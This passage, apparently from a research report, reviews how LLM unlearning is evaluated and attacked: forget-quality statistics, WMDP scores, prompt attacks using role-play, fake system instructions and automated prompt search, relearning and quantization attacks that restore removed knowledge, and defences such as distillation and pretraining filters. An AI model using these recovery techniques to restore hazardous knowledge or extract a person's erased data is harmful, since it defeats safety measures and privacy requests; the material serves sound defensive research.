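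Forget quality compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the reference model's, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If 60% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.7, compared with 50% of the reference model's, the gap at 0.7 is 10 percentage points. The test finds the largest gap at any value and calculates the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models' ratios followed the same distribution. That probability, the p-value, is the forget quality. A score near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, and researchers usually treat a score below 0.05 as showing that the models differ.

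### Why a high score doesn't show that knowledge is gone

A high p-value may only mean that the test had too few questions to detect a difference. With 40 questions, the largest gap has to reach 13 questions, or about a third of them, before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 400 questions, a gap of about a tenth of them is enough.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, shows how much this matters. Two of the tested methods, SPUL and ICUL, don't change the model's weights but add material to the prompt that steers the model away from the unwanted answers. The gaps in the table follow from the scores and the test's formula.

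| Method | Forget quality, 40 questions | Largest gap | Forget quality, 400 questions | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUL | 0.266 | 22.5 points | 0.001 | about 14 points |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 20 points | 0.006 | about 12 points |

With 40 questions, both methods score well above 0.05 although the weights still encode everything. As the forget set grew, the gaps shrank, but the scores fell because a larger test can detect smaller differences. Gupta and colleagues conclude instead that the two methods get worse as the forget set grows.

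Forget quality also depends on a few fixed answers, so it can miss strange behaviour in a model's other answers. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, asked several models about the profession of one invented author's father. Reference models made plausible guesses, such as dermatologist or photographer. A model unlearned with a method called inverted hinge loss repeated the word "the", although the method's forget quality was close to perfect on that forget set. The researchers then compared models in pairs, sampling 100 answers per question from each model and measuring the probability that the other assigned to them. No unlearned model was as close to a reference model as two reference models were to each other.

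The test is still useful for comparing unlearning methods. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) compared 13 measures of unlearning on a model that handles images and text, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test best distinguished models that had the knowledge from models that didn't. A low score is good evidence that unlearning failed, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it worked.

### What 25% means on WMDP

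Experts wrote WMDP's questions, about 4,000 on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, to approximate hazardous knowledge without revealing it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigns the highest probability. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used CUT, a close relative of RMU, to reduce a 7-billion-weight Zephyr model's score from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity.

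On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing about the subject should score about 25%, but so should one that knows every answer and always picks B. A model whose internal state turns to noise when it reads about viruses could also score about 25%. If a model knew the answers and consistently avoided them, its score would fall well below 25%, revealing that it knew them.

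A score of 25% can also mean that unlearning has broken the model. In tests reported in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all lowered WMDP scores to between 24% and 27%. But scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test that also has four options per question, fell from 58% to between 23% and 27%, so the models did no better than guessing on general knowledge either. Researchers therefore report both scores, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes the ideal as about 25% on WMDP with MMLU almost unchanged.

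A score of 25% may not be the right target for unlearning, because a model never trained on hazardous material could probably rule out some wrong options using ordinary biology, and so might score higher. WMDP doesn't come with a reference model that would show how much higher.

Li and colleagues recognised that a model might keep hazardous knowledge without revealing it in its answers. They trained a simple classifier to read the right option from the unlearned model's internal state, and it did only slightly better than guessing. This was reasonable evidence at the time that the knowledge was gone, but Shone and Dunlap have since found correct answers still ranked first in many unlearned models. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), some models that scored near 25% were among those that regained the most after further training.

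### Attacking models that had passed

Asking plain questions doesn't show whether a determined user could still get the information. Gupta and colleagues tested this by attacking versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion weights, that had been unlearned with one of four methods: NPO, RMU, SimNPO or AltPO. AltPO trains the model to give a plausible alternative answer. They left out SPUL and ICUL because those methods scored low on larger forget sets.

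The attacks covered the 40 questions about two invented authors. A second model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. It used eight kinds of prompt: role-play, claims of authority, fake system instructions, direct questions, hypothetical questions, multiple choice, structured reasoning and text completion. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, judged how much of the right answer each reply revealed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a successful recovery.

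| Method | Forget quality | Average recovery | Lowest, by kind of prompt | Highest, by kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

Before unlearning, the model's average recovery rate was 87.5%, so unlearning seemed to give little protection. Multiple-choice prompts were the least effective against every method. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a blog post about the study, describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

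However, Gupta and colleagues don't report attacking a model that was never trained on the facts being tested, so some of the recoveries could be guesses. For example, one question is where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and a model could guess the answer, Kuwait City, from his name. Another is whether he is male or female. Retrying failed prompts also gives a model more chances to guess correctly.

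The judge also accepted some wrong answers. One model's answer described Al-Kuwaiti's parents as an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. The answer scored 0.739, possibly because it contains 11 of the 14 words in the right answer, in the same order. Gupta and colleagues support the judge's scores by showing that they correlate strongly with a measure of word overlap, but that measure has the same weakness. Maini and colleagues found that a Llama model scored 0.36 out of 1 on it before fine-tuning on TOFU's fictional authors, and 0.98 afterward.

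One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. The judge had counted two wrong answers as recoveries and missed a correct one, which scored 0.190, just below the threshold. Ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate how often the judge is wrong.

The missing control could change the conclusion. NPO's 72.8% would be close to the best possible result if a model never trained on the target data scored 70% with the same prompts and judge, but it would mean NPO had removed very little if that model scored 10%.

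Some of the recoveries clearly weren't guesses, though. The NPO model reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing. So it is safe to conclude that models with high forget quality can still output what they were supposed to forget, but not that they do so about three-quarters of the time. The study also covers only one small model and two invented people, whereas facts about a real person may appear in many documents.

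Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages, and 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. This low rate doesn't mean that other languages are safer, because the researchers asked the questions without any attack and measured word overlap instead of using the judge. They found no leaks in Arabic or Hindi, but if they compared the replies with English answers, even a correct reply in either language would have had almost no words in common with them.

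### Searching for a prompt that works

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for prompts that recover information a model was meant to unlearn. An attacking model writes up to 1,500 variations on a question, and a judge scores the replies. The attacker then rewrites the 20 most successful prompts, and this repeats for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts. The method needs no access to the tested model's weights.

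On 400 TOFU questions, put to a Llama model with 1 billion weights, plain questions recovered between 0% and 4.75% of the answers, depending on the unlearning method. REBEL recovered between 8.25% and 60%. On 100 WMDP biology questions, REBEL raised the scores of six unlearned 8-billion-weight models from 21–32% to 31–93%.

REBEL's attacker is given the right answer, which a real attacker wouldn't have. It is told not to include the answer in its prompts, but it sometimes does. In one example, the hidden answer was that an author grew up in Karachi, and the attacker's prompt mentioned her childhood in Karachi. The model had already named the city in reply to the plain question, so the leak was real, but the later prompts made the model seem to retain more than it did.

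The WMDP results are harder to interpret, because an attack succeeds as soon as one rewording makes the right option the most probable. If a model that was only guessing had an independent 25% chance on each rewording, it would get at least one of ten right 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Real rewordings are not independent, and thousands of them raised the scores for two of the six methods to only 31% and 33%. But some rewordings also changed the question's meaning, and Rybak and colleagues report no results for a model never trained on the material. The 93% therefore does not measure how many answers the model still knew.

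The two studies also rank the methods differently. RMU was the easiest of four methods to attack in Gupta and colleagues' study but the second hardest of seven in REBEL's TOFU tests, with a recovery rate of 16.5%. The studies used different models, forget sets and judges, and REBEL's judge was much stricter. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers obtained it.

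### Asking indirectly

A model that has unlearned the answer to one question may still answer another that depends on the same fact. *GONE* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this, built from public databases of facts. If a model has unlearned that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, the benchmark tests it with a reworded question and with one that describes him as the physicist who developed relativity. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that a model can infer a fact it seems to have forgotten from related facts, even when it is not very confident of those related facts.

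If a model can still infer something about Susan after her erasure request, this doesn't always mean that unlearning has failed, since a model retrained without her records might make the same inference from other people's. Comparison with a model never trained on her records would show whether the answer comes from those records or from data the developer was entitled to keep.

### What a developer can say after these tests

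The developer usually can't calculate forget quality for Susan's records. If the model learned them in pretraining, making a reference model would require repeating pretraining. The developer could instead tell her: "We asked the model for your phone number and address in 2,000 ways, including attempts to trick it, and it did not reveal them." It should also tell her when it ran the tests, which version of the model it tested and what kinds of prompts it used. The developer should ask the same questions before unlearning, because if the prompts didn't produce her number then, their failure to produce it afterwards is little evidence that the unlearning worked.

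A developer that has tried to remove hazardous knowledge could publish the model's WMDP and MMLU scores before and after unlearning, along with the results of the strongest attack it tried. If the results support it, the developer could say the model "performs no better than guessing on WMDP, and our attacks did not change that", but it should not say that the model no longer has the knowledge.

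## Relearning attacks and other tests that change the model

If unlearning leaves a fact in a model's weights but blocks the model's access to it, thousands of prompts may fail to bring it out. Researchers therefore also test unlearned models by changing their weights, usually with a relearning attack, in which they train the model a little further and check whether the supposedly removed knowledge returns. In tests on TOFU, *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found relearning attacks substantially more aggressive than prompts.

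Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run a relearning attack, and so can customers of a company that lets them fine-tune a private model. The results are hard to interpret, because a model that answers questions about viruses after further training on virology may have recovered what it used to know or learned the answers from the new text.

### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

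Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell these two possibilities apart:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no clues about one another.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining text never contains the answers to the final questions. If the facts are independent and the model still answers correctly, the answers must have been in its weights before retraining. Unlearning often hides many facts in the same way, so retraining on some of them can bring back the rest.

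The test works only if the questions are independent of each other. One of Deeb and Roger's datasets lists 20th-century events and their dates. Learning the dates of other events doesn't help a model decide whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. But if all the questions were about one virus, learning the answers to most of them might help with the rest, and a good score would prove nothing. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, because some of its questions relied on the same information.

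They used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They measured the result as

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Retraining still brought back much of the unlearned knowledge even when RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

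A recovery rate of 88% overstates how much knowledge survived, because both accuracies include lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% on questions with four options, and the unlearned model scores 61.6%, or 88% of that. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the original model is 45 points above guessing and the unlearned model is 36.6 points above it. About 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing has therefore returned. A model that knew nothing and guessed every answer would still have a recovery rate of about 36%.

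The results differed for facts the researchers had added by fine-tuning, which were random birth years for people with random names. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%, which could be little better than guessing. Models also learn TOFU's fictitious authors through fine-tuning, so a method that does well on TOFU may do much worse on Susan's records if the model learned them in pretraining.

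A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case by training a model to hide certain people's birth years while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. They caution that hiding might be harder to undo when it arises naturally.

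The test also works only for knowledge that researchers can divide into independent facts. It doesn't cover skills such as programming, and some hazardous knowledge is more like a skill than a set of facts.

### Other results from 2024

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that an attack could need little training. They fine-tuned versions of the Zephyr model on ten examples from the retain set, which covers neighbouring subjects such as general biology. The table gives scores on WMDP's biology questions.

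| Version of Zephyr | Before fine-tuning | After ten retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Trained to refuse | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Ten examples of ordinary biology are very unlikely to have contained the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology. With 1,000 examples, all three altered versions recovered fully. The last row gives a comparison with refusal training, the ordinary safety training that teaches a model to decline hazardous questions. RMU was undone more completely than refusal training was, although RMU's designers had meant it to remove knowledge.

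An attacker may not have even a sample of the developer's data. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used public articles related to 15 WMDP questions to generate paragraphs of general background, and checked that these contained no direct answers to the test questions. They fine-tuned unlearned models on the paragraphs and had GPT-4 rate the models' written answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The average score of a model unlearned with gradient ascent rose from 1.27 to 6.2, close to its level before unlearning.

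This is weaker evidence than the multiple-choice results. GPT-4 rated how good and relevant an answer seemed, so a model that had been producing gibberish would score better as soon as it could write coherently about viruses again. Some of the rise may therefore reflect recovered fluency rather than recovered hazardous facts. For models trained with RMU, Hu and colleagues could easily restore multiple-choice answers, but not the ability to complete sentences.

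Unlearned knowledge can return without any further training when a model is compressed. People often compress models to run them on smaller computers, commonly by storing each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that, with unlearning methods designed to protect other knowledge, models retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83% after compression to 4 bits.

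Rounding could have this effect if unlearning changes the weights only slightly. Suppose the nearest permitted values are 0.3 and 0.4, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.34. Both numbers round to 0.3, so that weight is the same in the original and unlearned models after compression. Plain gradient ascent had ruined the model, which is the only reason its unlearning appeared to survive compression.

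### Why unlearned answers come back

Hu and colleagues tested one explanation on lists of first names. They trained a model on lists in which "Anthony" was sometimes followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn those lists until it never produced the pair. Next they retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". If the pair had appeared seven times in the original training, the retrained model produced it in all 100 tests. It produced the pair in 97 tests if the pair had appeared five times, in 23 if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the link between them.

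In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that using text on the same topic as the unlearned material gives a relearning attack much less advantage than researchers first thought. The main evidence for that advantage came from a benchmark called BLUR, which compared retraining sets after one pass through each. The sets differed in size, so models trained on the larger ones received more updates. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of steps for every set and used the best score reached during training, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, "lorem ipsum", the meaningless filler text used in page layouts, brought back about as much of the unlearned material as text about Harry Potter did.

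They argue that similar sentence structure matters more than topic. In their main experiment, a model unlearned ten of TOFU's fictitious authors. They tested it by giving an author's birthplace and date of birth and asking for the full name. They then compared two retraining sets. One contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, so it included their names. The other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining on the same authors brought back none of the missing names, but a few steps of retraining on the different authors brought missing names back.

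This seems to have happened because the answers in the forget set all had similar wording, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Unlearning suppressed the repeated wording more than the names. When retraining on other authors restored the wording, the model produced the names again too.

This suggests rewriting the forget set in many different ways before unlearning. When Yoon and colleagues did this and then ran 50 unlearning steps, no names returned, however long they retrained the model. The model also kept more of its knowledge of the other authors, with an average score of 0.31 compared with 0.16 without the rewriting.

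TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, so the effect may be weaker for a person whom websites describe in many ways. But many personal records are uniform too. A company that fine-tunes a model on its staff directory might bring back Susan's phone number even though she has never worked there. A fine-tuning service that checked customers' data for mentions of Susan would find nothing wrong.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for an explanation in the model's internal state. This state varies a lot from text to text in a few directions, called dominant components, and very little in the others, called minor components. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change in the dominant components, but much less of the change in the minor ones.

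Their approximate theory gives the share of a change that retraining reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−c·σ²·T)

Here σ² is how much the internal state varies in a given direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If an attack reverses 90% of the change in a dominant direction, it would reverse only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance, and would need 100 times as many steps to reach 90% there. The formula simplifies training by treating it as nearly linear. Xiao and colleagues also argue that retraining signals in the minor directions tend to cancel out, so even unlimited training couldn't reliably restore those directions.

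### Does the test teach the answers?

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) objects that some tests teach a model new knowledge, which is then counted as recovered. The paper demonstrates this with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed. After training on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors in TOFU, Phi-1.5 did significantly better on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known. It must have learned patterns that the biographies share. A relearning attack that used these questions could therefore seem to recover knowledge that the model never had.

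Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about automatically optimised prompts. Łucki and colleagues had found a string of 100 tokens that raised the RMU model's WMDP biology score to 53.9% when placed before each question. Each token is one of about 32,000, so the string can carry roughly 1,500 bits. Storing the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes roughly 1,430 bits, so the string could have held those answers.

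That calculation shows only what was possible. Łucki and colleagues optimised their string on just six questions, so it is unlikely to have held the answers to hundreds of others. Feng and colleagues showed, however, that a string can raise the score of a model that has not undergone unlearning. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP answers, optimised a string on it, and gave that string to the original Llama model, whose score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried some answers across or helped the original model use knowledge it already had.

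Feng and colleagues also object that the result depends on the form of the question. An attack like Łucki and colleagues' scored 53.9% when researchers took the most probable letter as the model's answer, but 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote. Fine-tuning attacks also restored the model's choice of letters more fully than the probabilities it gave to the text of the answers, especially in models unlearned with NPO. Choosing the right letter is evidence that some information remains in the weights, but a poisoner needs usable instructions. Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers test several formats and state an "injection budget", meaning how much information their attack could have added to the model.

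The re-teaching objection doesn't apply to some of the evidence. Compressing a model to 4 bits adds no text, so it can't teach the model anything. Yoon and colleagues counted only exact full names in their experiment, and questions about other authors could not have taught the model that a particular author was called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

As a control for their random birth years, Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never learned them. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so RMU's high recovery rate on the same facts must have come mostly from information already in the weights. They could not run this control for facts learned in pretraining, since that would have required a version of Llama 3 pretrained without them. For those facts, where the recovery rates were 88% and above, the argument depends on how independent the facts were of one another.

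The most convincing control compares how fast an unlearned model relearns the material with how fast a reference model learns it for the first time. A control is needed because any capable model will eventually learn a subject from enough text about it. Both models train on the same text, so if the unlearned model improves much faster, the difference comes from its weights.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made this comparison using models small enough to train from scratch. They trained one model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's predictions on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. An unlearning method that adjusts outputs could hardly match the reference more closely, and someone questioning the two models could barely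 tell them apart.

Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps. The bilingual model regained its Korean much faster than the reference learned the language. The same happened when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. They also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the reference. It learned Korean at about the same speed as the reference, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what remained in its old weights.

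Developers can rarely afford to run this control on a commercial model. They could run it on a smaller model to choose an unlearning method, but could not assume that the method would work equally well on a larger one.

### Methods built to resist relearning

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that a model can resist relearning for bad reasons. The researchers attacked 11 versions of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, each made with a different unlearning method. They also measured how much unlearning had changed the loss's sensitivity to the weights on both hazardous and ordinary text.

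| Effect of unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained on WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Large change on hazardous text, small change on ordinary text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Large change on ordinary text | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 points |

The models treated with ATU, RSV and Obliviate regained nothing because those methods had removed almost nothing. The models in the last row regained little because unlearning had wrecked them. Gradient ascent, for example, raised the model's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text about a thousandfold. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. A developer who published only the accuracy regained could make either failure look like a success. Also publishing the accuracy before and after unlearning and the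 results of a general ability test would reveal the problem.

Sharpness-aware minimisation can make unlearning more durable. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), ordinary NPO leaves a model in a narrow valley of the unlearning loss, where a small change to the weights is enough to undo the unlearning. At each step, sharpness-aware minimisation looks for the small change that would do the most harm and trains the model to withstand it, which leads to a wider valley. The benefits have been modest. Xiao and colleagues found that it helped inconsistently and often damaged other abilities, and in Lee and colleagues' tests its protection weakened considerably under longer attacks.

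Xiao and colleagues based their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), on their explanation of relearning. MCU leaves the dominant components out of the internal state when calculating the unlearning loss, so training mostly changes the minor ones. They combined it with an earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes dominant components from the weight updates.

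The table shows the results of Deeb and Roger's test on another Llama model with 8 billion weights. The underlying method, MLP Breaking, changes the output of the layers where researchers think models store many facts. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.0% in biology and 57.6% in cybersecurity.

| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained |
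|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU made little difference by itself, and most of the improvement came from CIR. But when the two were combined, the model still scored close to chance in biology after retraining, and its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU had fallen only from 65.1% to 64.5%. The combination also did better than CIR alone on two other models.

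These results are much better than those of 2024, but they don't show that the knowledge is gone. The attack had a fixed budget, and the theory behind MCU predicts that changes to minor components will be slow to reverse, not that the information is removed. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks and compression for future work. Compression is an obvious next test because it worked so well against earlier methods.

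The approach with the strongest evidence is distillation into new weights, where a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues made a teacher unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division, then trained a student from random weights to imitate it. The student learned the abilities the researchers wanted to keep. It relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data.

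Training a student from scratch takes a great deal of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. They calculated its weights as

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. The student starts as an exact copy when α is 0, and from random weights when both α and β are 1. Raising α made the student more resistant to relearning, but it then needed more training to recover its other abilities.

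At its strongest setting, this method made a model as resistant as one retrained without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining. The larger saving may be in sorting the data, because retraining requires the developer to find all the unwanted material, whereas Lee and colleagues needed to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The results were less clear on WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied a weaker version of the method to Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, and trained the student on only 0.015% as much text as Google used for pretraining. The method made unlearning more resistant to relearning, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers expect that a developer with more computing power and data would do better, but nobody has yet shown this for a large model.

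Distillation suits the developer with the dangerous model better than it suits Susan. Companies already distil large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, so unlearning beforehand would add little cost. But the teacher trained on Susan's records, which can still influence the student through the teacher's predictions. The student may even process her records directly, because the method uses unsorted pretraining text. The developer therefore couldn't tell her that the new model was made without her data.

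### What "withstands N steps on M examples" means

A developer might announce that an unlearned model "withstands 500 steps of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples". That claim covers only the attacks the developer tried, and a slightly different attack may succeed. In Łucki and colleagues' tests, the NPO model recovered only partly with ten examples but fully with 1,000. Some methods in Lee and colleagues' study held up reasonably well after 40 steps but much less well after 500. Yoon and colleagues showed that the wording of the examples can matter more than their subject.

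The result of an attack also depends on its learning rate and training length. Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of both on a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, and reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the unprotected model. A developer who tried only one learning rate might have concluded that the protection worked.

The size of the test also limits what the developer can conclude. With 157 questions, the margin of error is up to about 8 percentage points, so a score of 30% after retraining could come from a model that is only guessing or from one that has regained a modest amount of knowledge.

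No developer can promise that a model will withstand unlimited training, because anyone with the weights and a good textbook can teach it the subject again. A more meaningful promise is that an attacker has no head start after unlearning: "In our tests, this model relearned the material no faster than a model that had never been trained on it." To support this claim, the developer needs a suitable reference model, such as one trained on filtered data.

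Without a reference, the developer can still report the results: "We fine-tuned the model on 628 related questions at six learning rates. Its best score on 157 other questions was 30%, compared with 64% before unlearning." It should also publish the number of steps, the format of the questions and the effect of unlearning on general ability.

The developer could fine-tune a test copy of the model on other people's directory entries, then ask it for Susan's phone number. Phone numbers suit this test because one person's number gives almost no clue to another's. If the model gave her number, the developer would know that unlearning had only suppressed it. If it didn't, the developer could tell her, "Further training on other people's records did not make the model reveal your number", but not that the number was gone from the weights.

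## Removing or withholding hazardous capabilities

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. A developer who doesn't want a model to help with weapons or hacking can instead filter those subjects out of the training data. A model trained on the filtered data can also serve as the reference model that relearning tests need.

The developer first has to decide what to leave out, because hazardous biology, unlike a list of Susan's records, has no clear boundary.

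### How pretraining filters work

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on the kind of biology that WMDP tests. Their most thorough filter worked like this:

1. Collect labelled examples. The team used 24,453 papers that WMDP's creators had selected as close to hazardous biology, and 66,360 papers on general biology.
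2. Make a list of warning terms. A language model extracted technical terms from papers in the first group, and the team kept 6,178 of them. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks.
3. Score the remaining documents with a classifier, a small model that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It gives each part of a document a probability of being on the target subject.
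4. Choose a threshold, and remove any document with a part that scores above it.
5. Replace the missing text with other text, and train a new model from random weights.

The threshold determines how much harmless text the developer loses. At 0.5, the filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents. The team mostly used 0.0105, at which the filter removes a document if the classifier gives any part of it at least about a 1% chance of being on the target subject. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two warning terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining set, or about 35 million documents.

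Most of those 35 million documents were probably harmless. In a test on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of those on the target subject, but 56% of the documents it flagged were false alarms. That proportion is probably higher in real training data, because the target subject is far rarer on the web than in the test, where it made up more than a third of the documents.

Even a filter that catches 98% of the target documents leaves some behind. If a dataset contained 100,000 of them, about 2,000 would remain.

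Filtering the training data takes little extra computation if it is done before training. The full process added 0.83% to the computation used for training. A developer who decides to filter afterwards has to retrain the model.

Developers can keep more of the harmless text by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents. A textbook, for example, could stay in the training data without its few worrying passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing tokens reduced unwanted abilities as much as removing documents, with less damage to other abilities.

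### What filtered models still know

O'Brien and colleagues made the WMDP biology test stricter because a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a second version that never showed the model the four options together, and instead compared the probability the model assigned to each answer. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

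| Filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Warning terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Warning terms, with the classifier added for the final training stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Warning terms and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

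When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the best filter only halved the model's advantage over guessing, from 18 points to 9. Filtering hardly changed general ability.

These scores suggest that a model never trained on hazardous material should get about 35% of the 868 questions right, not 25%. The true figure could be a little lower, since some target documents probably got past the filters. An unlearned model that scores 25% may therefore have lost knowledge of ordinary biology or be avoiding right answers.

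O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public version of the test, and they caution that even this model could not compete with other open-weight models of its size.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. The model's score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the model's advantage over random guessing, which scores 25%, fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

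Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters. They compared six ways of detecting harmful text. A large Claude model with written instructions on what to flag did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1, and a much smaller model they had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Running the large model over all the training data would have cost too much, so they used the small one and tried adding the large one as a second step. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the trained model's score on hazardous questions, but filtering with both slightly raised it.

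The researchers suspect their test was unrealistic. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude write some by answering exam questions, and real web pages look different from those answers. A developer who reports only a classifier's accuracy therefore says little about what the filtered model knows.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another project that had filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that a model can be abusive without knowing precise facts, whereas technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents that a developer can remove.

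### Teaching a filtered model the subject

Unlearned models often recover with a little further training, even on unrelated text. To see whether filtered models do the same, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on the 24,453 papers that WMDP's creators had selected, going through them twice for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one.

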